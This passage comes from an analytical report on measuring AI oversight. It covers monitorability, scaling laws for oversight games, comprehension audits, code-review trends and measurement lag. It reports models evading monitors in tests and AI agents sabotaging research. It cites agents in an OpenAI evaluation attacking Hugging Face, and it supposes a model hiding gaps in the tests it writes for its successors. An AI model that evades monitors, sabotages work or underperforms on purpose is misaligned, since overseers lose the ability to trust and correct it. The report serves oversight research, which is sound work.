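It is unclear how good a warning controllability gives. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on which instruction and which monitoring test were used. With only 12 models, a rank correlation must also exceed about 0.59 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Controllability is worth tracking, but it can't replace measuring how much a monitor catches.

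OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The first point applies to the results on deliberate evasion, but not to the lower monitorability scores, which OpenAI also found in tests that gave the model no reason to hide anything. A better-behaved model may still be the safer one to release, but the claim that it behaves better depends partly on monitors that now detect less.

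### When the model outgrows its monitor

Companies often want to use an older or smaller model as a monitor because it is cheaper and they trust it more. They therefore need to know how much more capable the monitored model can become before the monitor stops being useful. METR reported early results on this in late 2025, from tests in which a model did one software task while secretly trying to do another. Models with longer time horizons were better monitors but also better at evading monitors. Monitors did much better when they had access to the monitored model's reasoning.

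In a related test with science problems, monitors that could read the reasoning were better at detecting hidden work if it took many tokens or if the model was less likely to succeed at it. A single detection rate therefore doesn't show how much detection varies with the task. As models learn to do more without writing anything down, the same monitor will detect more kinds of misbehaviour poorly. METR hopes to turn such results into scaling laws, which a company could use to work out how much weaker than the model its monitor can safely be.

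Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, attempted something similar with games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat oversight. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo is the system that chess uses, and it turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating in the game, and E_H is the rating of the model it oversees. The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and 9% when it is 400 points lower.

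The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers. They expected a line with two flat ends. A model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from being slightly smarter, and one that already plays perfectly can't improve. Between those points, the rating should rise steadily. A simple counting game showed this pattern, and the researchers went on to four games that resemble oversight:

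| Game | What the players do | Oversight success when the overseen model is 400 points ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

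These percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. The next table applies the formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming that general ability adds equally to both players' ratings.

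| Number of steps | Players equally good at equal ability | Overseer 300 points better at equal ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |

Nested oversight helps only if the task already favours the overseer, and even then too many steps make it less effective. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. Debate came closest to this, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained almost nothing on most of the question sets.

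The exact percentages shouldn't guide a safety decision. Role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and a language model decided who had won each wargame. The debates assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate against the judge. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people.

The Backdoor Code result also shows how a reviewer's falling success rate can mislead. Stronger models got past the reviewer more often, but mainly because they were better at writing a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. A company that tests its monitors should therefore record separately how often the model managed the bad action and how often the monitor caught it.

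The company should also repeat its planted cases with every new model, using both the old monitor and the latest one. If the old monitor's catch rate falls from 95% with the previous model to 80% with the new one, but the latest monitor catches 94% with the new model, the company needs the stronger monitor. If both monitors catch only 80% with the new model, it is more likely that the model leaves less evidence.

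### Losses that nobody tracks

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), the full report on UK AISI's May 2026 study, argues that current oversight relies on properties that AI systems happen to have now and may lose. UK AISI warned that some of these losses could go unnoticed.

| Source of evidence | Current use | What could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The most informative source | Models may do more of their reasoning without text |
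| Actions | A minimum level of oversight where harmful acts are obvious | Subtle sabotage can look like an honest mistake |
| Activations | Simple methods are entering production use | The more advanced methods are still experimental |
| Memory and messages | Current systems store and send text that people can read | Future systems may use formats that people can't read |
| Training for honesty | Mostly early research | Honesty in training may not carry over to real use |

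The report rates the likelihood and severity of more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI R&D is fully automated. These ratings are useful for choosing what to measure, but they are the researchers' own judgments. The experts disagreed, for example, about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that write down their reasoning, and about whether monitoring models' actions would be enough to prevent harm.

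The results for GPT-6 Astra are relevant to that second disagreement. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal most highly destructive behaviour. But if a model does poorly on a safety research task, its actions often don't show whether it was unable or unwilling to do better. Action monitoring may therefore be enough to stop an agent from deleting a database but not to show that its research is honest.

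Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, describes present oversight as "Not great, not terrible". He thinks people can usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaves, but have much more trouble catching a harmful tendency that the model is unaware of. A planted test in which a model follows an instruction to misbehave covers only deliberate misbehaviour, so a high detection rate on it may be weak evidence that monitoring would catch these tendencies.

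Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on, measure them regularly, and forecast whether they will last, so that the claims don't "silently expire". For example, a company might argue that its monitor is adequate because no model can carry out a certain kind of sabotage without writing down its reasoning. The sabotage would take a person 80 minutes. If models can do such work without written reasoning only when it would take a person up to 20 minutes, and that limit doubles every six months, the argument will stop holding in a year. A company that measured the limit only once would not know when its argument would stop holding.

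Redwood Research (2026) makes a similar proposal for changes in architecture, which could reduce monitorability much faster than gradual gains in ability do. It says AI companies should regularly report, with outside verification, how far their models' architectures allow reasoning or communication that people can't read. Verification matters because a developer has a commercial reason to adopt a more efficient architecture and play down the loss of monitorability.

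### Learning from real incidents

Chan and colleagues' tenth metric counts incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real AI research and development, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour, and records the severity of each. Unlike planted cases, these incidents involve behaviour that nobody requested. A rising rate suggests that demand for oversight is growing.

A company can count only the incidents it finds. If 30 incidents occur in each of two quarters and its detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, it will find 12 and then 18, and misbehaviour will seem to have risen by half. Incident counts are therefore hard to interpret without planted tests from the same period. Companies also need to agree on what to count. In July 2026, agents working on an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked a different company, Hugging Face, so a strict definition might include the attack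 only if it also interfered with the evaluation.

That attack gives one real data point on time to discovery. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

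Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company could have stopped the attack but wasn't using those safeguards where they were needed. A retrospective test is weaker evidence than a planted case, though, because the testers already know what happened. OpenAI has since extended its internal monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training runs and evaluations.

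The date of discovery alone also doesn't show where the delay arose. A company should record when the behaviour began, when a monitor first raised an alarm, when a person understood the alarm, and when someone stopped the agent. If the alarm came within a minute and nobody opened it for a week, a better monitor wouldn't help.

Averages of discovery times are biased too, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose a company had nine incidents in a year. It found five, after 2, 4, 7, 20 and 90 days, and the other four have stayed hidden for more than 90 days. The median for the five known incidents is 7 days, but the median for all nine is 90 days.

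Planted cases can correct for this, because the company knows how many it planted. It could place harmless imitations of bad actions in its ordinary logs, without telling the staff who handle alarms, and time how long each one takes to reach a person who can respond. Any case still undetected after a month would be recorded as taking longer than a month instead of being left out of the average.

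## Measuring whether people still understand and check the work

When a company requires a person to approve every change to its code, staff can comply without understanding the changes, and the approval records won't show whether they did. Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude "leads" has the same problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that its definition has a person supervise the work and approve the result, but doesn't require that person to understand it.

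They also quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code. Two remarks can't show how common this is. Tests of automated monitors can't either, because they measure what software catches. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it.

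### When output outgrows the reviewers

AI may one day produce work that is too difficult for people to follow, but they can run out of time to review it long before then. Suppose a team makes 1,000 code changes a month and its reviewers have 500 hours, or 30 minutes per change. If output doubles every four months and the reviewers' hours stay fixed, the time available after t months is

minutes per change = 30 × 2^(−t/4)

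| Month | Changes per month | Time available per change | Share reviewed if each review still takes 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 7.5 minutes | 25% |
| 12 | 8,000 | 3.75 minutes | 12.5% |
| 24 | 64,000 | 28 seconds | 1.6% |

Individual changes are no harder to understand than before. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay the problem by only four months. If the company requires a person to approve everything, reviewers have to skim, and the approval rate stays at 100%.

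The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and many teams' output grows more slowly. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 2.8 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024, a doubling every 18 months. But Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would already have cut a 30-minute review to under four minutes if review hours had stayed the same.

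### Four records a company could keep

Four of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose bear on human review:

| Metric (their number) | Data needed | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions (7) | A short survey at each major decision | Low once the company has defined which decisions count | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researcher time allocation (8) | Software that sorts on-screen work into categories | Moderate, mostly for the software and for protecting privacy | Time spent doesn't show attention or quality |
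| Defects by level of review (9) | Defects in a sample of AI-made work, and how closely people reviewed it | The highest of the four | Misses defects that nobody ever finds |
| AI permission lists (14) | Each action AI may take and the approval it needs | Fairly low, since companies already set access controls | Practice may differ from the list |

The survey for metric 7 would cover decisions such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. Respondents would say whether AI drew up the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and what human oversight there was. A company could add these questions to the form that people already sign to approve a training run. It could also question two people involved in the same decision separately, to see how subjective the answers are. Because the answers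 reveal a lot about a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them to governments in confidence.

For metric 8, an AI system could classify what is on researchers' screens into activities such as writing code, directing agents or reviewing their output. The share of time spent on review means little unless output is also measured. If that share rises from 10% to 20% while output quadruples, each piece of work gets half as much review time. The software also can't distinguish reading a page from leaving it open, and it misses thinking done away from the computer.

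A permission list (metric 14) records whether agents may change production code, start training runs or open sensitive data, and what human approval each action needs. Approval can become a formality. If every training run needs a person's approval, but the median approval takes 20 seconds and nobody has refused a request in six months, the company should check whether anyone reads the requests. A permissive list isn't necessarily dangerous, because very reliable systems need less oversight.

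### Why reviewed code can look worse

Metric 9 comes closest to measuring whether review works. For a random sample of AI-made code changes, data analyses and training-run logs, the company records how people reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects found, including when they were found and how serious they were.

The results can mislead. In a hypothetical case, a company tracks 1,000 AI-written changes for 90 days after release. Its reviewers had approved most of the easy changes with little scrutiny and spent their time on the hard ones.

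| Type of change | Defects found later, no human review | Defects found later, detailed review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 10 of 500 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Hard | 10 of 50 (20%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| All | 20 of 550 (3.6%) | 36 of 450 (8%) |

Detailed review halves the defect rate for both easy and hard changes. But when the two are combined, reviewed changes have more than twice the defect rate of unreviewed ones, so a manager who saw only the totals in the bottom row might conclude that review is harmful and cut it.

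To correct for this, the company can apply each rate to the full mix of 600 easy and 400 hard changes. It would expect 92 defects without review (12 from easy changes and 80 from hard ones) and 46 with detailed review (6 from easy changes and 40 from hard ones). This works only if the company can tell which changes are hard before it knows which ones failed. A safer method is to pick some unreviewed changes at random, give them a detailed review, and count the defects the reviewers find.

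That extra review also helps with a second bias, the tendency to miss more defects in code that nobody reads. If half of the defects in the unreviewed changes stayed hidden for the 90 days, their true defect rate would be 7.3%, not the measured 3.6%. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. For a scientific analysis, experts may not agree on what counts as a defect.

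### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can't see how AI companies review their code, but open-source projects do much of their review in public. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Developers there submit each set of changes as a pull request, and others can comment on individual lines. The table compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with June 2026. The last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

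| Pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of merged requests that a person other than the author reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, in reviewed requests | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, while the share of requests that people reviewed changed much less. This is consistent with people still approving code but reading it less closely. The lower review rate for AI-written code is less clear, because the difference disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of requests.

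Comments per line fell mostly because requests got longer, and comments per request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts include computer-generated files and copied libraries, which few reviewers would read, so the decline in attention may be smaller than it looks. Reviewers may also have less to say if automated tools have already fixed the minor problems.

It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. By October 2025, only about 3% of all requests had traces of AI, but comments per line had already fallen by 28% in requests without detected traces. The study can't detect AI use that leaves no traces, so actual use may have been much higher, but something else could also have reduced the comments.

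The study also tracked "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of their requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in projects active in every quarter of the study, the June figure was 44%, close to the early 2024 rate, so most of the drop comes from a change in which projects were in the data. There is good evidence that reviewers write fewer comments per line but only weak evidence that they understand less, and practice inside AI companies may be quite different.

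### What people learn when AI writes the code

A reviewer who has enough time still needs the skill to spot a mistake. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI makes it harder for people to gain that skill. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

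The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because the study had so few participants, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

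The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
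| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later. The participants were also learning something new, whereas a senior researcher may understand AI-written code from long experience. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn less from a task when they do it with AI, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

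*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, even though they had chosen whether to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in skill. A company therefore can't judge its staff's understanding from their output and has to test them without AI.

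Such a test needs supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An online quiz that staff take unsupervised could have the same problem.

### Comprehension audits

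Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination instead, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors, ideally working inside the company, pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The contribution may include hundreds of code changes and agent runs, and the person who directed the work and accepted the results has to answer questions about all of it.

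The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or new, or show warning signs such as a drop in review comments. They study the code and records first and tell the team about the audit only when they schedule the meeting. The meeting is soon enough afterward that the team has little time to cram.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time. Nobody has to know everything, but someone has to be able to explain each important part. How much they must know depends on the subject:

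| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, how the team worked | Detailed answers, including why the team made its choices and how the software can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | A good grasp of the results and of any anomalies |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

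In one of the paper's examples, a fictional case drafted by an AI model, a program runs many training experiments and sends the best model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, then says that the program excludes runs that stop early from the ranking. In fact, the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether that has happened. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change and the automated tests had passed.

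After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm the team has fixed the problem. A gap in a less important part leads to a conditional pass with a deadline. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board. Individuals face no discipline, since people who fear for their jobs are more likely to hide what they don't know.

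The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 10% would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of that size, with two auditors working for three months. Excluding the auditors' training and access setup, it would take about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of staff time, which is little for a large AI company.

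But 22 audits are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If two teams fail, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 29%. A company would need about 200 audits before a change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate had doubled from 10% to 20%. At the pilot's pace of two a week, each set would take almost two years. The audits are therefore better for finding individual failures than for tracking a trend. Minor gaps in understanding should be more common than outright failures, so counting them, as Bodkin and colleagues plan to do, would show a trend sooner.

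The audits have no real-world track record. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, a pilot that finds no gaps could mean that staff understand their work or that the auditors can't detect when they don't. To tell which, the pilot could include, without telling the auditors, a few people who have had only a day to study someone else's project. If these people pass, the examination is too easy.

### Does anyone need to understand code that AI has checked?

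Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions that few people inspect. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to suggest how AI could help people build more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. If automated reviewers catch more mistakes than people do, having staff study the code could waste their time and even make the work worse, since people sometimes overrule a system that is right.

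Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown automated review to be good enough. They want people to keep understanding the work until a developer can make a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They add that automated safeguards are software too, so people have to understand them to know whether they are reliable. They also note that even researchers who want to fully automate AI research describe its safety as an unsolved problem.

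The compiler comparison is incomplete because people can test a compiler against the programming language's definition of a correct translation, whereas an agent often works from a vague request. In the example of the unfinished runs, the code may have done what the agent intended but not what the team wanted. An automated reviewer could catch this only if someone had told it what the team wanted.

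Human understanding of the work matters more when automated review misses more mistakes. Suppose agents make 100 serious mistakes, and a person who understands the work catches 40% of those that get past the automated reviewer. If the automated reviewer catches 95, the person reduces the remaining mistakes from 5 to 3. If it tends to miss the same mistakes the agents miss and catches only 60, the person reduces them from 40 to 24.

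Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, understanding is valuable only if it prevents harm, and nobody has yet shown that teams that pass comprehension audits release fewer serious defects than teams that fail. A company could test this by combining the audits with metric 9 and comparing contributions of similar difficulty that went through the same automated review. Until then, Bodkin and colleagues have the stronger argument when the code trains, tests or monitors models, because a mistake in that code can disable the checks that would have found it. Their argument is much weaker for routine code whose failures are easy to notice and undo.

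## Calculating the delay and the research that would shorten it

A count of defects found in the 90 days after release describes code that agents wrote months earlier, perhaps with a weaker model than the one staff now use. Capability tests also arrive late. The effect of the delay depends on its length and on how fast the measured quantity is changing.

### Where the time goes

Before a change in capability can affect a decision, testers have to build a test that shows it, get access to the model, run the test, check the results and publish them. A company or government then has to act. Strictly speaking, acting comes after the measurement, but models keep improving in the meantime, so it belongs in the same sum:

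total lag = building + access + running and checking + publishing + acting

The time it takes to build a new test, even if it is a year, adds to the delay only if the old test stops working before the new one is ready.

METR says that running and checking the tests behind a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff connect to the new model and learn how it behaves, then choose a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They run the model six times on each task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, so faster computers would hardly shorten the process. However, the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs fixing, which adds time. AI models and keyword searches then flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs and settle the scores.

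Testing a model before release can make results available on launch day, but the test is less thorough. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, used five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary. Its summary appeared on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text. Evaluations with deeper access take longer. Mother Jones reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks.

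### How much changes during the lag

If a quantity doubles every D months, then during a lag of L months

growth = 2^(L/D)

For example, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026 and warned that its suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published results from the replacement suite on 20 November, 196 days (about 6.4 months) later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow 3.5-fold in that period (1.8 doublings). If a model had a 16-hour horizon in May, its successor would have had a horizon of about 55 hours by the time METR could measure it.

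| Doubling time | Growth in 196 days |
| --- | --- |
| 89 days (METR's January estimate since 2024) | 4.6-fold |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 3.5-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.8-fold |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 2-fold |

The lag could also be longer than 6.4 months, because the suite was failing before May. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the period to February, already described it as "nearly saturated". If the count starts on 20 February, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the page, the lag is nine months, with 5.6-fold growth over that time.

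METR started work on longer tasks before models reached the ceiling, and its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says that this work was already under way. By the same formula, if a suite takes nine months to build and should stay useful for another six, its hardest tasks have to be 2^(15/3.6) = 18 times as long as the best model's horizon on the day work begins. If that horizon is 40 hours, the hardest tasks have to be 720 hours long, or 18 working weeks.

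The formula describes a smooth trend, but the leading model improves in jumps. Six months could pass with no new leader, or with two. On an index that rises by a steady number of points each year, a lag puts the measurement behind by a number of points rather than by a factor. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises about 7.5 points in 6.4 months.

The factor also applies only to the kind of work that the doubling time describes. Naam argues that from June to October 2026, horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend. If so, a late measurement of real work would be less out of date. A 3.5-fold rise also isn't always a large gain. Fithian finds that going from 4 to 15 minutes may be a very small step for an AI system, and too few models have attempted tasks of several days to show whether going from 16 to 55 hours is a large step.

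### A ledger of lags

The table lists changes and the dates on which people outside the developer got a measurement of them. The codenames for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates on which it finished training them come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Change | Date | Outside measurement | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | METR's time horizon, 20 February | 15 days |
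| OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | METR's time horizon, 4 February 2026 | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 4 | September–October 2026 | METR's report, 5 November | up to 9 weeks |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 3 | August–September 2026 | METR's report, 5 November | 5 weeks to 3 months |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 2 | July 2026 | METR's report, 5 November | 3 to 4 months |
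| Models outgrow METR's suite | 8 May 2026 | First results from the new suite, 20 November | 6.4 months |
| Anthropic's progress speeds up | October 2025 | METR's report, 5 November 2026 | 12 to 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 come out | by August 2026 | No METR time horizon in August | open |

An average of the finished rows would be too short, because it would leave out models that METR never measures.

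The longest completed delay arose mainly because a change of pace can be detected only after several new models, and the most informative ones in this case were private. Slow testing contributed little, so earlier access to the internal scores would have shortened the delay more than a faster test.

The time taken to act is a separate part of the delay. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal by that point, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. METR's contrary evidence appeared two to three months after the risk report. If the models had already reached that point in August, Anthropic could have spent those months without protections that its own plan called for.

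Some measurements are never fully published. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, but the evidence remains private. Anthropic says it is concerned that releasing it could speed up other developers. METR and Anthropic could agree to release it after a year, when competitors would have less use for it. Outsiders could then check METR's judgment, though too late to inform any decision about the models concerned.

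A study can also become obsolete while it runs. By late 2025, METR's second trial of AI's effect on developers had about 40 participants and 300 completed tasks, already more than the first trial. By February 2026, developers' habits had changed so much that METR considered the method unreliable.

Calculating the total lag shows where effort is best spent. In a hypothetical case, a test already exists, getting access takes 4 weeks, running the test and checking the results takes 2, publishing them takes 3, and acting on them takes 8. During those 17 weeks, horizons grow 2.1-fold if they double every 3.6 months. Halving the time for running and checking reduces that growth only to 2.0-fold, while halving the time to act reduces it to 1.8-fold.

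### Why measurements of oversight take longer

Nobody can calculate the growth factor for oversight, because there is no agreed scale on which to measure a doubling time. Two companies might both report a "monitorability score" of 0.8 and mean different things. An observer who knows that a measurement is nine months old may still not know whether the monitors have since become slightly worse or useless.

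Many oversight measurements also happen only once. If a company repeats a test every R months, a change that occurs at a random time goes unmeasured for R/2 months on average. For a yearly test, that is six months, plus the time it takes to check and publish the results. If nobody repeats the test, it never detects later changes. UK AISI warns that many of the properties oversight depends on lack repeated measurements.

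Defect counts have a built-in delay. If a company tracks each code change for 90 days after it is merged, follow-up for changes merged from January to March ends on 29 June. A month of analysis delays the report until the end of July, when the average change in the sample is five and a half months old. If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest agents then have horizons almost three times as long as those of the agents that wrote the code.

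The company could shorten the follow-up from 90 days to 14 by counting only the defects found in the first two weeks. If 40% of defects are usually found by then, 12 early defects suggest about 30 in total. But if newer agents make subtler mistakes, people will take longer to find them, and the early count will fall even though review is getting worse.

### Estimating difficulty without timing people

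Research can more easily shorten the time it takes to build and run measurements than the rest of the delay. Getting access, publishing results and acting on them depend mostly on what companies and governments agree to do.

Human attempts take up most of the time needed to build a set of long tasks. If two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks, the attempts take 3,200 hours of paid work. If two experts instead each spent an hour per task estimating its length, the estimates would take 100 hours.

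METR has relied on such estimates for some time. Fithian reports that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite, METR used an expert's estimate of how long the task takes a human, because it had no usable measured time.

An AI model can do the estimating too, but in METR's trial of the expenditure horizon, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were too low. They came to about 10 hours of work per 1% speed-up, which METR corrected to 16. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, interviews with two leading contestants indicated that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work. A model that sees only the finished contribution can easily miss those hours, which may explain the low estimates. Estimates for a month-long research task could be too low for the same reason.

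A shared error of this kind doesn't average out over many tasks. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the usual spread between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Testers can reduce the error by timing a few tasks. If the ratio of real to estimated time varies from task to task by the same factor of 2.3, timing one person on each of 10 randomly chosen tasks reduces the typical shared error to a factor of 1.3. With 32-hour tasks, this takes 320 hours, a tenth of the full programme.

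The correction fails if people can't finish the chosen tasks, since the missing times would probably be the longest. It also needs repeating for longer tasks, where estimators may be wrong by a different amount.

### Tests written by AI

AI could also write the tests, which would further shorten the time it takes to build them. But in the most direct evidence so far, reported by Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, although newer models did better than those from a year earlier.

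A model doesn't have to succeed often to save time, provided that experts can reject bad drafts quickly. AI drafting pays off if

review time per draft / share of drafts worth using < time to write one by hand

If an expert needs an hour to review a draft and eight hours to write a test, reviewing drafts breaks even when one in eight is useful. But the worst faults, such as an impossible requirement or a scoring program that accepts a cheat, take longest to find. If a proper review takes six hours, three quarters of the drafts must be useful to break even.

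METR's exercise also set a harder problem than many test builders face. Designing an evaluation requires judgment about what is worth measuring. Producing 50 more tasks on a pattern an expert has already chosen requires much less judgment, and a program can check part of the result. AI agents at Transluce already search for situations where other models fail, so AI can help find test cases even if it can't yet decide what to test.

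If a model writes only tasks it can solve, the resulting test suite can't measure abilities beyond the model's own. Builders can partly avoid this by choosing the answer first and building the task around it. For instance, hiding a fault in a large program is easier than finding it. But this method favours tasks with one hidden answer, which existing suites already overrepresent.

If a developer uses its newest model to write the tests for the next one, that model could deliberately leave gaps that make its successors look weak or harmless, and reviewers would struggle to notice them. Using another company's model, or several, to write the tests lowers that risk.

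### Adaptive testing

In an adaptive exam, each answer determines how hard the next question is, so strong candidates don't waste time on easy ones. The same idea could shorten running and checking. On a logistic success curve with slope β, one attempt at a task that the model has a chance p of passing adds

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

about the model's horizon. Statisticians use this quantity because the standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Information is highest at p = 50%. An attempt at a task that the model passes 95% of the time is worth about a fifth as much, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth.

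If the slope is 0.6, METR's average, then 43 independent attempts at tasks close to the horizon would give a 95% interval from half to twice the estimate. METR's standard procedure needs about 1,000 runs, many of them on tasks far too easy for a leading model. Using fewer runs would save computing time, but it would matter more that people spent less time checking runs for cheating.

The attempts have to be independent, however, and repeated runs of one task are not. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The number of independent attempts that n runs are worth is

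n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between runs. If GPT-5 passed the mixed tasks half the time, r is about 0.67, and six runs of the same task are worth only 1.4 independent attempts. An adaptive test should therefore usually try a new task instead of repeating an old one. The new task should also be of a different kind. Fithian counts only 79 task families in METR's 228 tasks, and a model tends to do similarly on tasks from the same family.

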